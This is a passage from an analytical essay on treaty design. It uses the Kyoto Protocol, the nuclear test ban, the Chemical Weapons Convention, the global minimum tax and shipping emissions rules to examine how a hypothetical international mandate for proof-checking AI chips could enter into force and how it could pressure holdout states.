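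Leading states would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee because they give up less under it. But as they pulled further ahead, they could develop threats that nobody had foreseen when they made the promise. A lagging state therefore has reason to bargain early, while it still has military and economic weight. *T* shrinks the longer a lagging state waits, but may grow for a state that is pulling ahead.

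A state might also hold out for a vote on the rules. If every approving state must sign a rule change, each of them can veto it for the whole industry, and members without a veto must accept what the others decide. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting that risk with baseline rules that a chip would fall back on if its current rules expired, and that would always allow small-scale computing. This would make joining safer for states without a veto, but Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be technically very hard to build. They also think major states would refuse any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

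### How the gain changes as others join

As more states join, more firms look for a way around the rule and have fewer places to go. In the ten-state example with a target strictness of 3, a state loses 2 by joining, after counting the extra safety. Suppose each member's firms also lose 1 in business to outsiders, who share it equally. The table shows how large a penalty each member must impose to bring in one more state. For simplicity, it leaves out the business that the joining state would itself lose.

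| States already in | Business won by each outsider | Penalty needed from each member | Business won if members shut out uncertified goods | Penalty needed from each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 2.11 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2.33 | 0.62 | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.22 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

If outsiders can sell freely to members, the first and last states are the hardest to attract. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of 1 on every outsider. No state wants to join until three others have, and then another six follow. The tenth stays out because it gains 11 by doing so and loses only 9 in penalties.

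The last holdout would then be in a strong bargaining position. If it joined, the other nine would each recover 1 in business and gain 2 in safety, for a total of 27, while the holdout needs only 2 to make joining worthwhile. It could demand far more than 2, and if it succeeded, any member would be tempted to leave and try the same.

The last two columns assume that customers are spread evenly over the ten states and that members keep out all uncertified AI goods. Outsiders can then sell only in outsiders' markets, so the last holdout has only its own market, gains 0.9 instead of 9, and becomes the easiest state to bring in. Members would have to enforce the ban on services sold across borders over the internet, where a holdout's firms could hide which hardware they had used.

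A small country could not get the full gain because it would not have enough electricity, chips and engineers to serve the other nine. The gain matters most when the last holdout is a large country.

### When buyers want certified products

The business term, *B*, can be negative. If buyers preferred certified AI, firms in a state outside the mandate would lose customers. In the first example, suppose staying out made the state's firms lose 8 in business instead of gaining 8. The state's overall gain from staying out would fall to 2, and members could bring it in with a penalty worth 5 percent of its AI exports.

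Some firms already pay for proofs that no law requires. Amazon's cloud business has built a formally verified authorization system, according to Donaldson. Petrie and Aarne report that some of the security logic on Nvidia's chips also appears to be formally verified. Proofs can reveal faults that ordinary use has missed. The work on xv6, for example, uncovered 11 bugs, including some that could crash the system.

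Buyers will pay for protection against harm to themselves but have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. A hospital might pay extra for software that provably keeps its records private, but it gains almost nothing from a proof that the same software cannot help someone attack a power grid in another country. The market may therefore support the rules that firms would have adopted anyway and leave rules meant to prevent catastrophes to governments.

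A firm in a holdout state could meet the demand for certified goods by using proof-checking chips for its foreign orders. But buyers would have to trust that those chips were genuine, and members could restrict factory and data-centre inspections to states that have joined. Exporters in a holdout state could then find it hard to sell their products as certified, however good their proofs were, which would give them a reason to press their government to join.

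## How entry thresholds worked in the Kyoto Protocol and the nuclear test ban

A holdout can demand much more if the agreement cannot take effect without it. In the 1990s, negotiators gave states that power by accident in the Kyoto Protocol and on purpose in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Kyoto Protocol, which capped industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions, did not require any particular state to ratify it, and it took effect after seven years. The test ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force after thirty years.

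### Kyoto's 55 percent

According to the United Nations treaty register, the Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that together produced at least 55 percent of the industrial group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. That group included Russia and the formerly communist countries of eastern Europe.

Getting 55 countries to ratify was easy, because developing countries had no caps and gave up almost nothing by doing so. Iceland was the 55th, according to *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories*. Reaching 55 percent of emissions was harder. The United States had produced 36.1 percent of the 1990 total, Russia 17.4 percent and Australia 2.1 percent.

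| Industrial countries that refuse | Share of 1990 emissions left | Can the Protocol take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 82.6% | Yes |
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | Yes |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

At first, no country could block the Protocol alone. In March 2001, President George W. Bush's administration announced that the United States would not ratify it. The remaining countries could then reach 55 percent only if Russia ratified.

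Nobody had chosen Russia for this role. Under a share rule, an agreement can take effect without any one state only while the largest states are willing to join. In the earlier example of five chip producers, no single producer could block an agreement that needed 55 percent of output, but if the largest refuses, any of the other four can block it.

#### What Russia obtained

The American exit made Russia's ratification decisive but made the Protocol less valuable to Russia. Russia had agreed to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut them by about a third, so it expected to have many spare emission permits to sell. The United States would probably have been the largest buyer.

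Other governments offered Russia some compensation. In the Marrakesh Accords of November 2001, they raised the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests from about 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004, the European Union concluded its talks with Russia on Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin said that the EU's flexibility would positively affect Russia's position on Kyoto, and Russia ratified the Protocol that November. It took effect on 16 February 2005.

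It is unclear how far the concessions to Russia were made in exchange for ratification. Russia also made concessions in the trade talks, and extra forest credits were worth little to a country with surplus emissions permits. The Marrakesh Accords also settled rules that every country needed, and a United Nations legal history credits them with leading to ratification generally.

European governments could not easily threaten to drop their climate policies if Russia refused to ratify, because they had legislated for their own emissions market in 2003. The market opened six weeks before the Protocol took effect. Europe's commitment to its own policies probably limited what Russia could demand, since a refusal would have blocked the treaty but not Europe's own cuts.

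The forest credits loosened the Protocol's caps. In a hardware mandate, the easiest way to win over a state whose ratification is needed to meet the entry threshold might also be to relax the rule for it, for example by exempting its military data centres.

#### Coverage after entry into force

An agreement has to meet its entry threshold only once, so Kyoto's threshold did nothing about later changes in participation or emissions. Canada later withdrew, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused to accept new caps for 2013 to 2020. Countries that did accept them produced only about 15 percent of the world's emissions. China, which never had a cap, had meanwhile become the largest emitter.

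The Kyoto Protocol's new emissions caps came in an amendment that needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, or 144 of 192, regardless of how much they emitted. It took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Governments that wanted the caps had applied them in the meantime.

### Why the test ban names 44 states

The test ban forbids nuclear explosions of any size. Governments negotiated it between 1994 and 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that decides by consensus. Johnson (2009) recounts the negotiations in *Unfinished Business*, using her own notes from the talks and her interviews with the negotiators.

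The eight states that mattered most for the test ban were the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) and three states that had stayed outside that treaty (India, Israel and Pakistan). Most other countries had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Many negotiators wanted the test ban to take effect after a set number of ratifications. Japan suggested 30 and Australia 60. Britain, Russia and China insisted that all eight nuclear-capable states be bound first. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a simple count could not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join.

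In March 1996, Britain suggested an entry formula for the test ban that would have required ratification only by the five recognised nuclear powers and India, Israel and Pakistan. Egypt and other Arab states would accept nothing that seemed to legitimise Israel's nuclear status, and Israel preferred to leave that status undefined. Japan and South Africa feared that the formula would weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some of the recognised nuclear powers disliked sharing a category with the other three states.

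So the negotiators needed a list that included the eight without appearing to single them out. The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, first proposed the 37 states that were to host certain monitoring facilities. In response, India withdrew its stations from the monitoring network. Ramaker then proposed the Conference members that the International Atomic Energy Agency listed as having nuclear reactors. There were 44, and the treaty cannot take effect until 180 days after all of them have ratified it.

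#### A warning and a missed alternative

India objected that a test ban would freeze weapons programmes at different levels and so preserve the nuclear powers' lead. It said it would not sign without a timetable for complete nuclear disarmament. George Perkovich, an American analyst of South Asia's nuclear politics, warned the negotiators in early June 1996 that requiring ratification by a state unlikely to sign would be self-defeating.

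On 20 June, Ramaker proposed that the strict list apply for five years. After that, the treaty would take effect automatically if at least 75 states had ratified it, unless one of them asked for a conference. The conference could bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds majority, and any ratifying state that disagreed could postpone its own membership. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the plan.

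Johnson doubts that any of the three nuclear powers would have abandoned the treaty over a looser rule. She cites, with the caveat "if true", a reported Russian message suggesting that the five nuclear powers could conclude the treaty among themselves. At the end of June, President Clinton apparently persuaded the British prime minister to be more flexible, but talks on the clause had already broken down. The negotiators had left the clause until last because its equivalent in the Chemical Weapons Convention had been settled easily at the end.

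The final text allows only a conference to discuss ways of speeding up ratification. It cannot waive the list.

### Nine states that can block it

By late 2026, 188 states had signed the test ban and 179 had ratified it. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts 35 ratifications among the 44 listed states.

| State | Position | Reason or connection to another state |
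|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | The Senate voted against ratification in 1999 |
| China | Signed | May be waiting for the United States |
| Russia | Withdrew its ratification in 2023 | Wanted the same status as the United States |
| India | Has not signed | Objected to a ban without a disarmament timetable |
| Pakistan | Has not signed | Has linked its decision to India's |
| Israel | Signed | Worries about inspections of sensitive sites |
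| Egypt | Signed | Wants all states, including Israel, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Iran | Signed | Can point to Israel and the United States |
| North Korea | Has not signed | Tested six times between 2006 and 2017 |

In the ten-state example, a threshold of ten worked because every state lost heavily if the treaty failed. The states blocking the test ban face no comparable loss. The major powers stopped testing anyway, so a state that withholds ratification already gets most of the treaty's benefits. Ratification would add a permanent legal ban and on-site inspections, and Israel is wary of inspections.

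Because states' reasons for not ratifying are linked, one refusal can sustain several others. Johnson suggests that India and Pakistan could ratify together, as France and Britain did in 1998.

A shorter list wouldn't have solved the problem. Six of the nine states blocking the treaty are among the eight that Britain wanted to bind. The United States preferred to require only the five recognised nuclear powers, but three of those are now blocking the treaty, including the United States. Only a threshold that named no states would have brought it into force. Ratifications reached Australia's suggested total of 60 around 2000, but the treaty would have begun without several of the countries it was meant to restrain.

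Russia's withdrawal of its ratification of the nuclear test ban shows another weakness of waiting for every required country to ratify. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, but the treaty never took effect, so in 2023 Russia could revoke its ratification without leaving a treaty that was in force. It remains a signatory and promised not to test as long as the United States doesn't.

### What works without entry into force

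A preparatory commission in Vienna has built most of the treaty's monitoring system. Its head, Robert Floyd, described the system in a November 2026 Kommersant interview by Черненко, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. More than 90 percent of the planned 337 stations and laboratories are ready, and Russia still operates the 32 on its territory. The network was designed to detect an explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, and it can now detect one of 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb.

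Nuclear tests have also become rare. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports more than 2,000 since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea began testing in 2006, all without having signed the treaty.

The test ban treaty is only part of the reason nuclear testing has nearly stopped. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations began, while France and China finished their final series before signing. States that expected to test again had good reason not to sign. But signatories have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and the monitoring network makes a large test almost impossible to hide.

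The current dispute is about smaller explosions, which are harder to rule out. On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing because other countries were doing so. His administration accuses China and Russia of secret tests, which China denies. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, describes the alleged tests as having very low yields. The monitoring network cannot settle such a dispute, and inspectors can visit a suspected site only once the treaty is in force.

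Kimball said in September 2026 that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, but that he believed it was still exploring its options. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in November, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency said Russia would respond proportionately to any test. That month, about 250 experts were in Namibia practising an inspection that the treaty does not yet allow.

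### Treaties with a lower bar

Other nuclear treaties began with fewer required ratifications.

| Treaty | Required ratifications | Signing began | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, which bans tests except underground | 3 named states | August 1963 | October 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 named states and 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |

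Johnson concludes that governments join treaties because they are persuaded rather than coerced. In her view, a treaty that takes effect early can build rules and institutions that attract the holdouts. China and France stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than twenty years before joining in 1992. Neither joined the Partial Test Ban, but France stopped testing in the atmosphere after Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice, relying partly on that treaty's wide acceptance.

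The evidence is mixed, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty either. Its low entry threshold did not bring them in, but it let the treaty take effect among the other states. Starting without some states works best when the members benefit even if those states stay out. The Partial Test Ban required ratification by three named countries, which carried little risk because all three had negotiated the treaty and wanted it.

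### Applying a treaty provisionally

States can apply a treaty before it enters into force if its text allows this or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which preceded the World Trade Organization, never formally entered into force, but its members applied it provisionally for almost fifty years.

Austria proposed a similar option for the test ban in 1995. The United States objected that a treaty applied provisionally could not legally compel a suspected state to accept an inspection. The final text neither provides for provisional application nor forbids it.

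Johnson later drafted an agreement, which the ratifying states could still adopt, to apply everything in the treaty except the entry rule. Ratifying states would take part unless they opted out, and signatories could opt in by written notice while their parliaments were still debating ratification. She intended this as a last resort if only one or two holdouts remained, and thought states might need it by about 2012, but nine holdouts remain in 2026. Ratifying states could use such an agreement to inspect one another, but China and Russia would have to opt in before anyone could inspect them.

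### Which states a hardware mandate should name

A hardware mandate modelled on the test ban might name the United States, China and the economies that dominate the chip supply chain, which are Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Each added name makes it less likely that the agreement will enter into force. If every named state has a 90 percent chance of ratifying and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them ratify is 81 percent for a list of two and 59 percent for a list of five. For a list of 44, it would be only about 10 percent even if each state's chance were 95 percent. These odds change if the states' decisions are linked. For example, if China would refuse whenever the United States did, naming both would add less risk than the calculation suggests, but a single refusal would be harder to reverse.

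A production threshold would also be difficult because Taiwan could not ratify as a state. TSMC made about 90 percent of advanced AI chips in 2024. If all of its output counted as Taiwan's, the recognised states could not reach a threshold above about 10 percent. Negotiators could leave Taiwan's output out of the total, or treat a separate inspection agreement with Taiwan as equivalent to ratification, though China might object to the second option.

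There is a good case for naming the United States and China. In the models of rivalry discussed earlier, each would rather race than restrain itself alone, so either could credibly threaten to abandon a mandate that left the other free. Naming both would also let either ratify first without being bound alone.

But requiring a particular state's ratification only helps if that state wants the agreement. China could object, as India did in 1996, that the rule would lock in a rival's lead. If China thought it could catch up only by running unproven programs, it might welcome the mandate's failure, and being on the list would let it veto the agreement. Negotiators would need to settle that objection before writing the list, perhaps with the guarantees about the balance of power that Aarne and Petrie describe.

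Cooperation from South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would matter a great deal for denying chips to outsiders, but the United States and China would probably not give up a mandate they both wanted because the Dutch parliament had rejected it. Requiring these countries to ratify before the agreement took effect would invite them to demand concessions, even though nobody would believe that the mandate would be abandoned without them. It would be safer to bring them in through supply agreements and require ratification by the United States, China and, say, any 20 other states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar rule, which required ratification by three named states and 40 others.

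A stalled hardware mandate would also do more harm than the stalled test ban. Governments can refrain from nuclear testing without building anything, and foreign seismometers can detect a large explosion. Without a mandate in force, chipmakers would have little reason to add proof checkers. The chips made without them each year would remain in use for years, and no instrument abroad could detect a data centre running an unproven program.

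Some parts of the mandate could start without the United States and China. Willing states could register chips, test proof checkers and train inspectors, much as the preparatory commission in Vienna built its monitoring network. The requirement that chips block unproven programs would wait until both countries joined. The treaty could also include a fallback like Ramaker's, which would let states that had ratified proceed after a fixed period even if countries other than these two had not.

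Provisional application could also help with ratification in the United States, which signed both Kyoto and the test ban but ratified neither. Ratifying a treaty normally takes a two-thirds Senate vote. A president could agree to apply a mandate provisionally from signing, as far as existing American law allowed, but a later president could end that arrangement just as easily.

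## Whether governments penalise powerful holdouts

If a hardware mandate took effect without the United States or China, its members would have to decide whether to penalise a state far more powerful than most of them. Nordhaus's climate club model assumes that members always charge non-members the tariff they announced. Real governments have faced this choice over chemical weapons, company taxes and shipping emissions. The United States was at some point the most important holdout in all three cases, and in the tax and shipping cases it threatened to punish the states that acted against it.

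### A trade limit that applies to every outsider

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and limits members' trade with states outside it. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them.

| List | Example | Members' trade with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | None |
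| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | None since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas that factories use to make plastics | Exports only if the buyer's government certifies a peaceful use |

Each member writes these limits into its own export laws. They apply to every non-member state, whatever its size, without a meeting to decide each case.

In early 1997, the United States had not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention was to take effect 180 days after any 65 countries had ratified it, and Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, so the US Senate could not stop it. If the Senate refused to ratify, American companies would eventually lose their trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with members, which already included Germany and Japan.

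The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby group, estimated that this could cost American firms as much as $600 million a year in export sales. That was only about 1 percent of the country's chemical exports, but the industry campaigned for ratification. The firms that would lose the sales were also the ones that would have to admit inspectors. In the earlier example of a uniform tariff, by contrast, AI firms gained from staying out while the tariff hurt steelmakers.

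The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. It would have failed if eight supporters had voted against it, so even a modest penalty could have been decisive. But nobody knows how many votes the estimate changed, and it came from a group that wanted the treaty. American law already required the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so the government gave up little by joining. This is good evidence that a small, certain penalty can help persuade a large, nearly willing state to join, but weak evidence about how a strongly opposed state would respond.

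China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention the day after the US Senate voted to approve it in April 1997, and Pakistan, Iran and Russia followed before the end of the year. By 2025 the convention had 193 members. Israel had signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither. Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, and foreign governments believe that North Korea keeps a large chemical arsenal. Decades of trade limits have not persuaded either country to join.

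Penalties that make no exceptions also fall on those unable to join. Taiwan cannot ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its chemical companies face the same trade limits as North Korea's. A hardware mandate that copied this rule would penalise TSMC unless negotiators wrote in an exception.

Governments have been much slower to punish members that cheat, a decision they must make case by case. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, and investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. Russia and China vetoed United Nations sanctions in February 2017. The convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

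### Taxing what a holdout leaves untaxed

The global minimum tax, or Pillar Two, aims to make multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. More than 130 governments agreed on it in 2021 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), though the agreement did not legally oblige any of them to adopt it.

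A global minimum tax faces a similar problem to a hardware mandate. If some countries raise their taxes, companies can move profits or headquarters to one that doesn't. *A Wrench in GLOBE's Diabolical Machinery* (Mason, 2022) explains how the negotiators responded by setting an order in which governments can collect the tax. If a company pays less than the 15 percent minimum, the country where it earns the profit has the first claim to the difference. If that country doesn't collect, the parent company's country may. If neither does, other members where the group operates collect it under the undertaxed profits rule and divide it according to the group's employees and assets in each country.

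Suppose a company based in country A earns 100 in country B, which taxes it at 5 percent. The company also operates in C and D, which have 60 percent and 40 percent of its employees and assets outside A and B. The table leaves out an allowance that shields part of the profits.

| Countries that apply the rules | B collects | A collects | C and D collect | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
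| B | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| A, but not B | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Only C and D | 5 | 0 | 6 and 4 | 15 |

Once C and D have the rule, the company pays 15 whatever A and B do. C and D make money by applying the penalty, so they have no reason to hesitate. B can no longer attract the company with a low rate, and by keeping one it gives up 10 that it could have collected itself. Mason reports that Switzerland, traditionally a low-tax country, proposed amending its constitution to adopt the tax for this reason.

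Enough countries have to adopt the rules first, or companies will arrange their affairs to avoid those that have. Mason also noticed a weak point in the European Union (EU), which chose to adopt the tax through a law that needed every member's consent. This let Poland and then Hungary hold it up, although neither could have resisted the rules economically. Both used their veto to demand funds that the EU was withholding over unrelated legal disputes. The EU eventually adopted the law in December 2022.

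#### The case that the tax would unravel

Cui (2024), in *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*, argues that the rules have much less power over holdouts than their supporters think. A main reason is that adopting the rules can leave the countries where multinationals have their headquarters worse off. In the example, suppose A adopts the rules and collects 10 from its own company. If the company's owners live in A, the country as a whole is no poorer, because the money has only moved from shareholders to the treasury. But B now has a strong reason to collect the 10 first. If it does, A's company still pays and A's treasury gets nothing, so A is 10 worse off than if it had never adopted the rules.

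A would then do better to repeal its rule, and B's top-up tax made sense only as a response to that rule. The threat of C and D's rule doesn't deter A from repealing, because C and D have nothing to collect while B taxes the profits in full. Cui also argues that in most realistic cases B would have no good reason to adopt a top-up tax just because C and D had their rule. So the whole arrangement could collapse if governments act to raise their own national income.

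That has not happened so far. At the start of 2024, 25 countries had final laws in force, and GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) counts more than 60 by August 2026. Two and a half years may be too short a test, and governments may care more about tax revenue than Cui assumes. But one prediction fits events well, since the country with the most to lose as a home of multinationals refused to take part.

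#### The American counter-threat

The Biden administration helped lead the 2021 agreement, but Congress never put it into law. The US tax rate is 21 percent, but *Why Does the UTPR Matter?*, by Alan Cole of the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, explains that the United States measures income differently and gives tax credits that can bring a company's rate below 15 percent by the international measure. Other countries could then collect the difference. In May 2023, before any country had the undertaxed profits rule in force, House Republicans introduced a bill to retaliate.

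In a memorandum of 20 January 2025, *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025), President Trump declared that the agreement had "no force or effect" in the United States. He gave the Treasury 60 days to propose protective measures against countries whose taxes reached American companies abroad. In May, the House passed a tax bill whose Section 899 would raise taxes on companies and investors from such countries.

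Section 899, a proposed US law, would have raised tax rates by 5 percentage points in the first year, with the increase growing to 20 points over four years, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Section 899 Proposed Legislation Would Increase US Tax Rates*. Some foreign business income taxed at 21 percent would eventually have been taxed at 41 percent. According to the accounting firm Grant Thornton's *Unpacking Section 899*, the surcharge would have stopped once the foreign country withdrew its tax.

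In the example, C collects 6 by applying the rule to a company from A. Suppose A is the United States, and C's own companies earn 100 there. Section 899 would cost those companies 5 in the first year, 10 in the second and 20 by the fourth. C might tolerate the first-year cost, which is less than the 6 it collects, but by the fourth year the cost would be more than three times that amount.

On 28 June 2025, the G7 (2025), which includes the United States, announced a shared understanding that would exempt companies with American parents from both the parent-country rule and the undertaxed profits rule, in recognition of existing US minimum taxes. The statement openly linked the exemption to the removal of section 899, which it called "crucial to this overall understanding". City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption* also presents the deal as a response to the threat in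 Congress.

The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement on 5 January 2026. The exemption covers financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). In principle any country with suitable taxes can qualify, but the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) reported that only the United States was recognised at the start.

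#### What the members kept

American companies must still pay top-up taxes to the countries where they earn their profits. In the table, B can collect the whole 15 from an American company, but if it doesn't, no other country is allowed to use the other two rules to collect the missing 10. Low-tax countries therefore still gain by adopting the tax, though they can no longer be sure that another country will collect the money if they don't.

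The US minimum tax is also easier to avoid. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, points out that it applies to a company's average tax rate worldwide. A company that earned $100 in a country with no tax and $100 in a country with a 28 percent rate would average 14 percent, enough to meet the American minimum. The international rules apply to each country separately and would require $15 in tax on the untaxed $100.

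Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, prefer this result to abandoning the tax. The members have continued to build the system. In September they agreed to review one another's laws, which each government had previously assessed for itself, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026). They also closed a loophole that let a country tax only the companies that would otherwise owe the money to another government.

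Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* reports that multinationals vigorously opposed the tax, complaining that complying cost them far more than the tax itself. The chemical companies took a different position in 1997. Penalised firms that oppose an agreement may ask their government to fight the penalty rather than join.

The exemption may also lead others to demand the same treatment, because companies based elsewhere now compete with American rivals that escape two of the three rules. The January package includes a review to check that the arrangement treats everyone fairly, but the United States would have to accept any remedy.

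### A shipping price stopped before it began

The United States intervened earlier in the dispute over shipping emissions. In April 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved draft rules called the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The rules would limit the greenhouse gases from ships' fuel, tighten the limit over time, and charge ships that exceeded it. They would cover ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tons, which produce more than 85 percent of the industry's emissions.

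A holdout would have gained little once the rules were in force. Ports in member states inspect foreign ships and do not treat those from non-members more favourably, so a shipowner could not escape the charge by registering a ship in a non-member country. Changes to this part of shipping law also take effect unless enough states object, without each government having to ratify them, so the charge was easiest to stop before the vote to adopt it.

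According to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee. In October 2025, governments met to adopt the rules but instead voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year. Adoption needed two-thirds of the votes, so the 49 states that opposed the delay could have adopted the rules only if no more than 24 states had voted against.

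It is unclear from the vote alone how much of the change came from the threats. Some governments had doubts about the charge itself, and oil producers had opposed it from the start. But a country that supported the charge would have faced American sanctions alone for benefits shared by the whole world.

After the delay, five days of talks in November 2026 still ended without an agreed text, and some delegations argued that the treaty the IMO wanted to amend doesn't permit mandatory charges, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports. On 4 December, governments put off the decision again. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports that adoption is now scheduled for October 2027, and that governments would have to approve a weaker alternative in April for it to be considered. The rules take effect about 16 months after adoption,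 so no charge is expected before 2029 and no compliance year before 2030, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

Most countries still supported the main parts of the framework in December, including the fund that the charges would pay for, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The United States instead proposes a voluntary reward scheme that would include liquefied natural gas. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, says it may go to the International Court of Justice.

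### Europe's charge at its own border

The EU has taken a different approach with its carbon border charge, which entered its full phase in January 2026. Importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity must pay for the carbon emitted in making these goods, at a price tied to the EU's own emissions market. They can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. The first payments, for goods imported in 2026, are due in 2027.

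The deduction gives foreign governments the same incentive that the minimum tax does. A country that charges its own steelmakers for carbon keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. But the incentive covers only goods sold to the EU, so a government could in theory keep the revenue by charging only its exporters.

Several governments have moved in the direction the EU hoped. Turkey passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a national emissions market, and its officials had cited the EU's border charge as a reason for one. China extended its emissions market in 2025 to steel, cement and aluminium, which make up much of the EU's list. But Chinese officials had been planning to add heavy industries for years, so the charge may have affected the timing more than the decision. Turkey is stronger evidence of the charge's influence because it sells about two-fifths of its exports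 to the EU.

Large trading partners have also pushed back. Russia began a complaint at the World Trade Organization in 2025, and India has objected repeatedly. In August 2025, the EU promised in a joint statement with the United States to work on "additional flexibilities" in how it applies the charge. It did not exempt American goods, but it made the promise while trying to limit American tariffs on EU exports.

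### How a holdout breaks up the members

A powerful holdout can stay out of an agreement by deterring only some members from penalising it. Suppose nine of the ten states have adopted a strictness of 5 and the tenth refuses. Joining would leave it 8 worse off, after counting the extra safety. Each of the nine announces a penalty of 1, for a total of 9, and the holdout replies that it will take 2 from every state that penalises it.

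If all nine members keep up the penalties, the holdout loses less by joining than by staying out, and each member gains 4 from its stricter rules. If one member gives in, the remaining penalty of 8 is just enough to make the holdout join. If two give in, the holdout stays out, and the seven that persist lose 2 each and gain nothing. A member that expects two others to give in does better by giving in too. The members therefore face an assurance game, and the holdout can stay out if it frightens two of them into giving in.

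Legislation helps governments penalise powerful holdouts, because a member whose law requires the penalty can't quietly drop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has this advantage, and so did the undertaxed profits rule. But the US could make its response automatic too. Under the proposed section 899, companies from any country with the rule would have paid more US tax until their government repealed it. This threatened all the members with the rule at once, and they gave way together by negotiating an exemption for US companies.

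The cost to members of penalising a holdout depends heavily on the holdout's size. Stopping the trade in a few chemicals with North Korea costs them almost nothing. The minimum tax was supposed to avoid the problem because members profited from applying it, and they still do against a small holdout. The United States could make applying it a loss for members because foreign companies earn so much there.

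The timing of the American threats also matters. The United States attacked the shipping charge before it had any revenue, administrators or companies that had already paid to comply. The minimum tax had all three in many countries by 2025, and most of it survived. A hardware mandate would be easiest to block before members had fitted the chips.

### What Washington and Beijing say about AI

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced support for anything like a hardware mandate. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their official announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), include no limits on what either country may build.

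US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on the talks in November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state news report. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. These are useful steps toward a mandate, since states have to agree on what to test before they can require testing, but neither government would be breaking a promise if it stopped.

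Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

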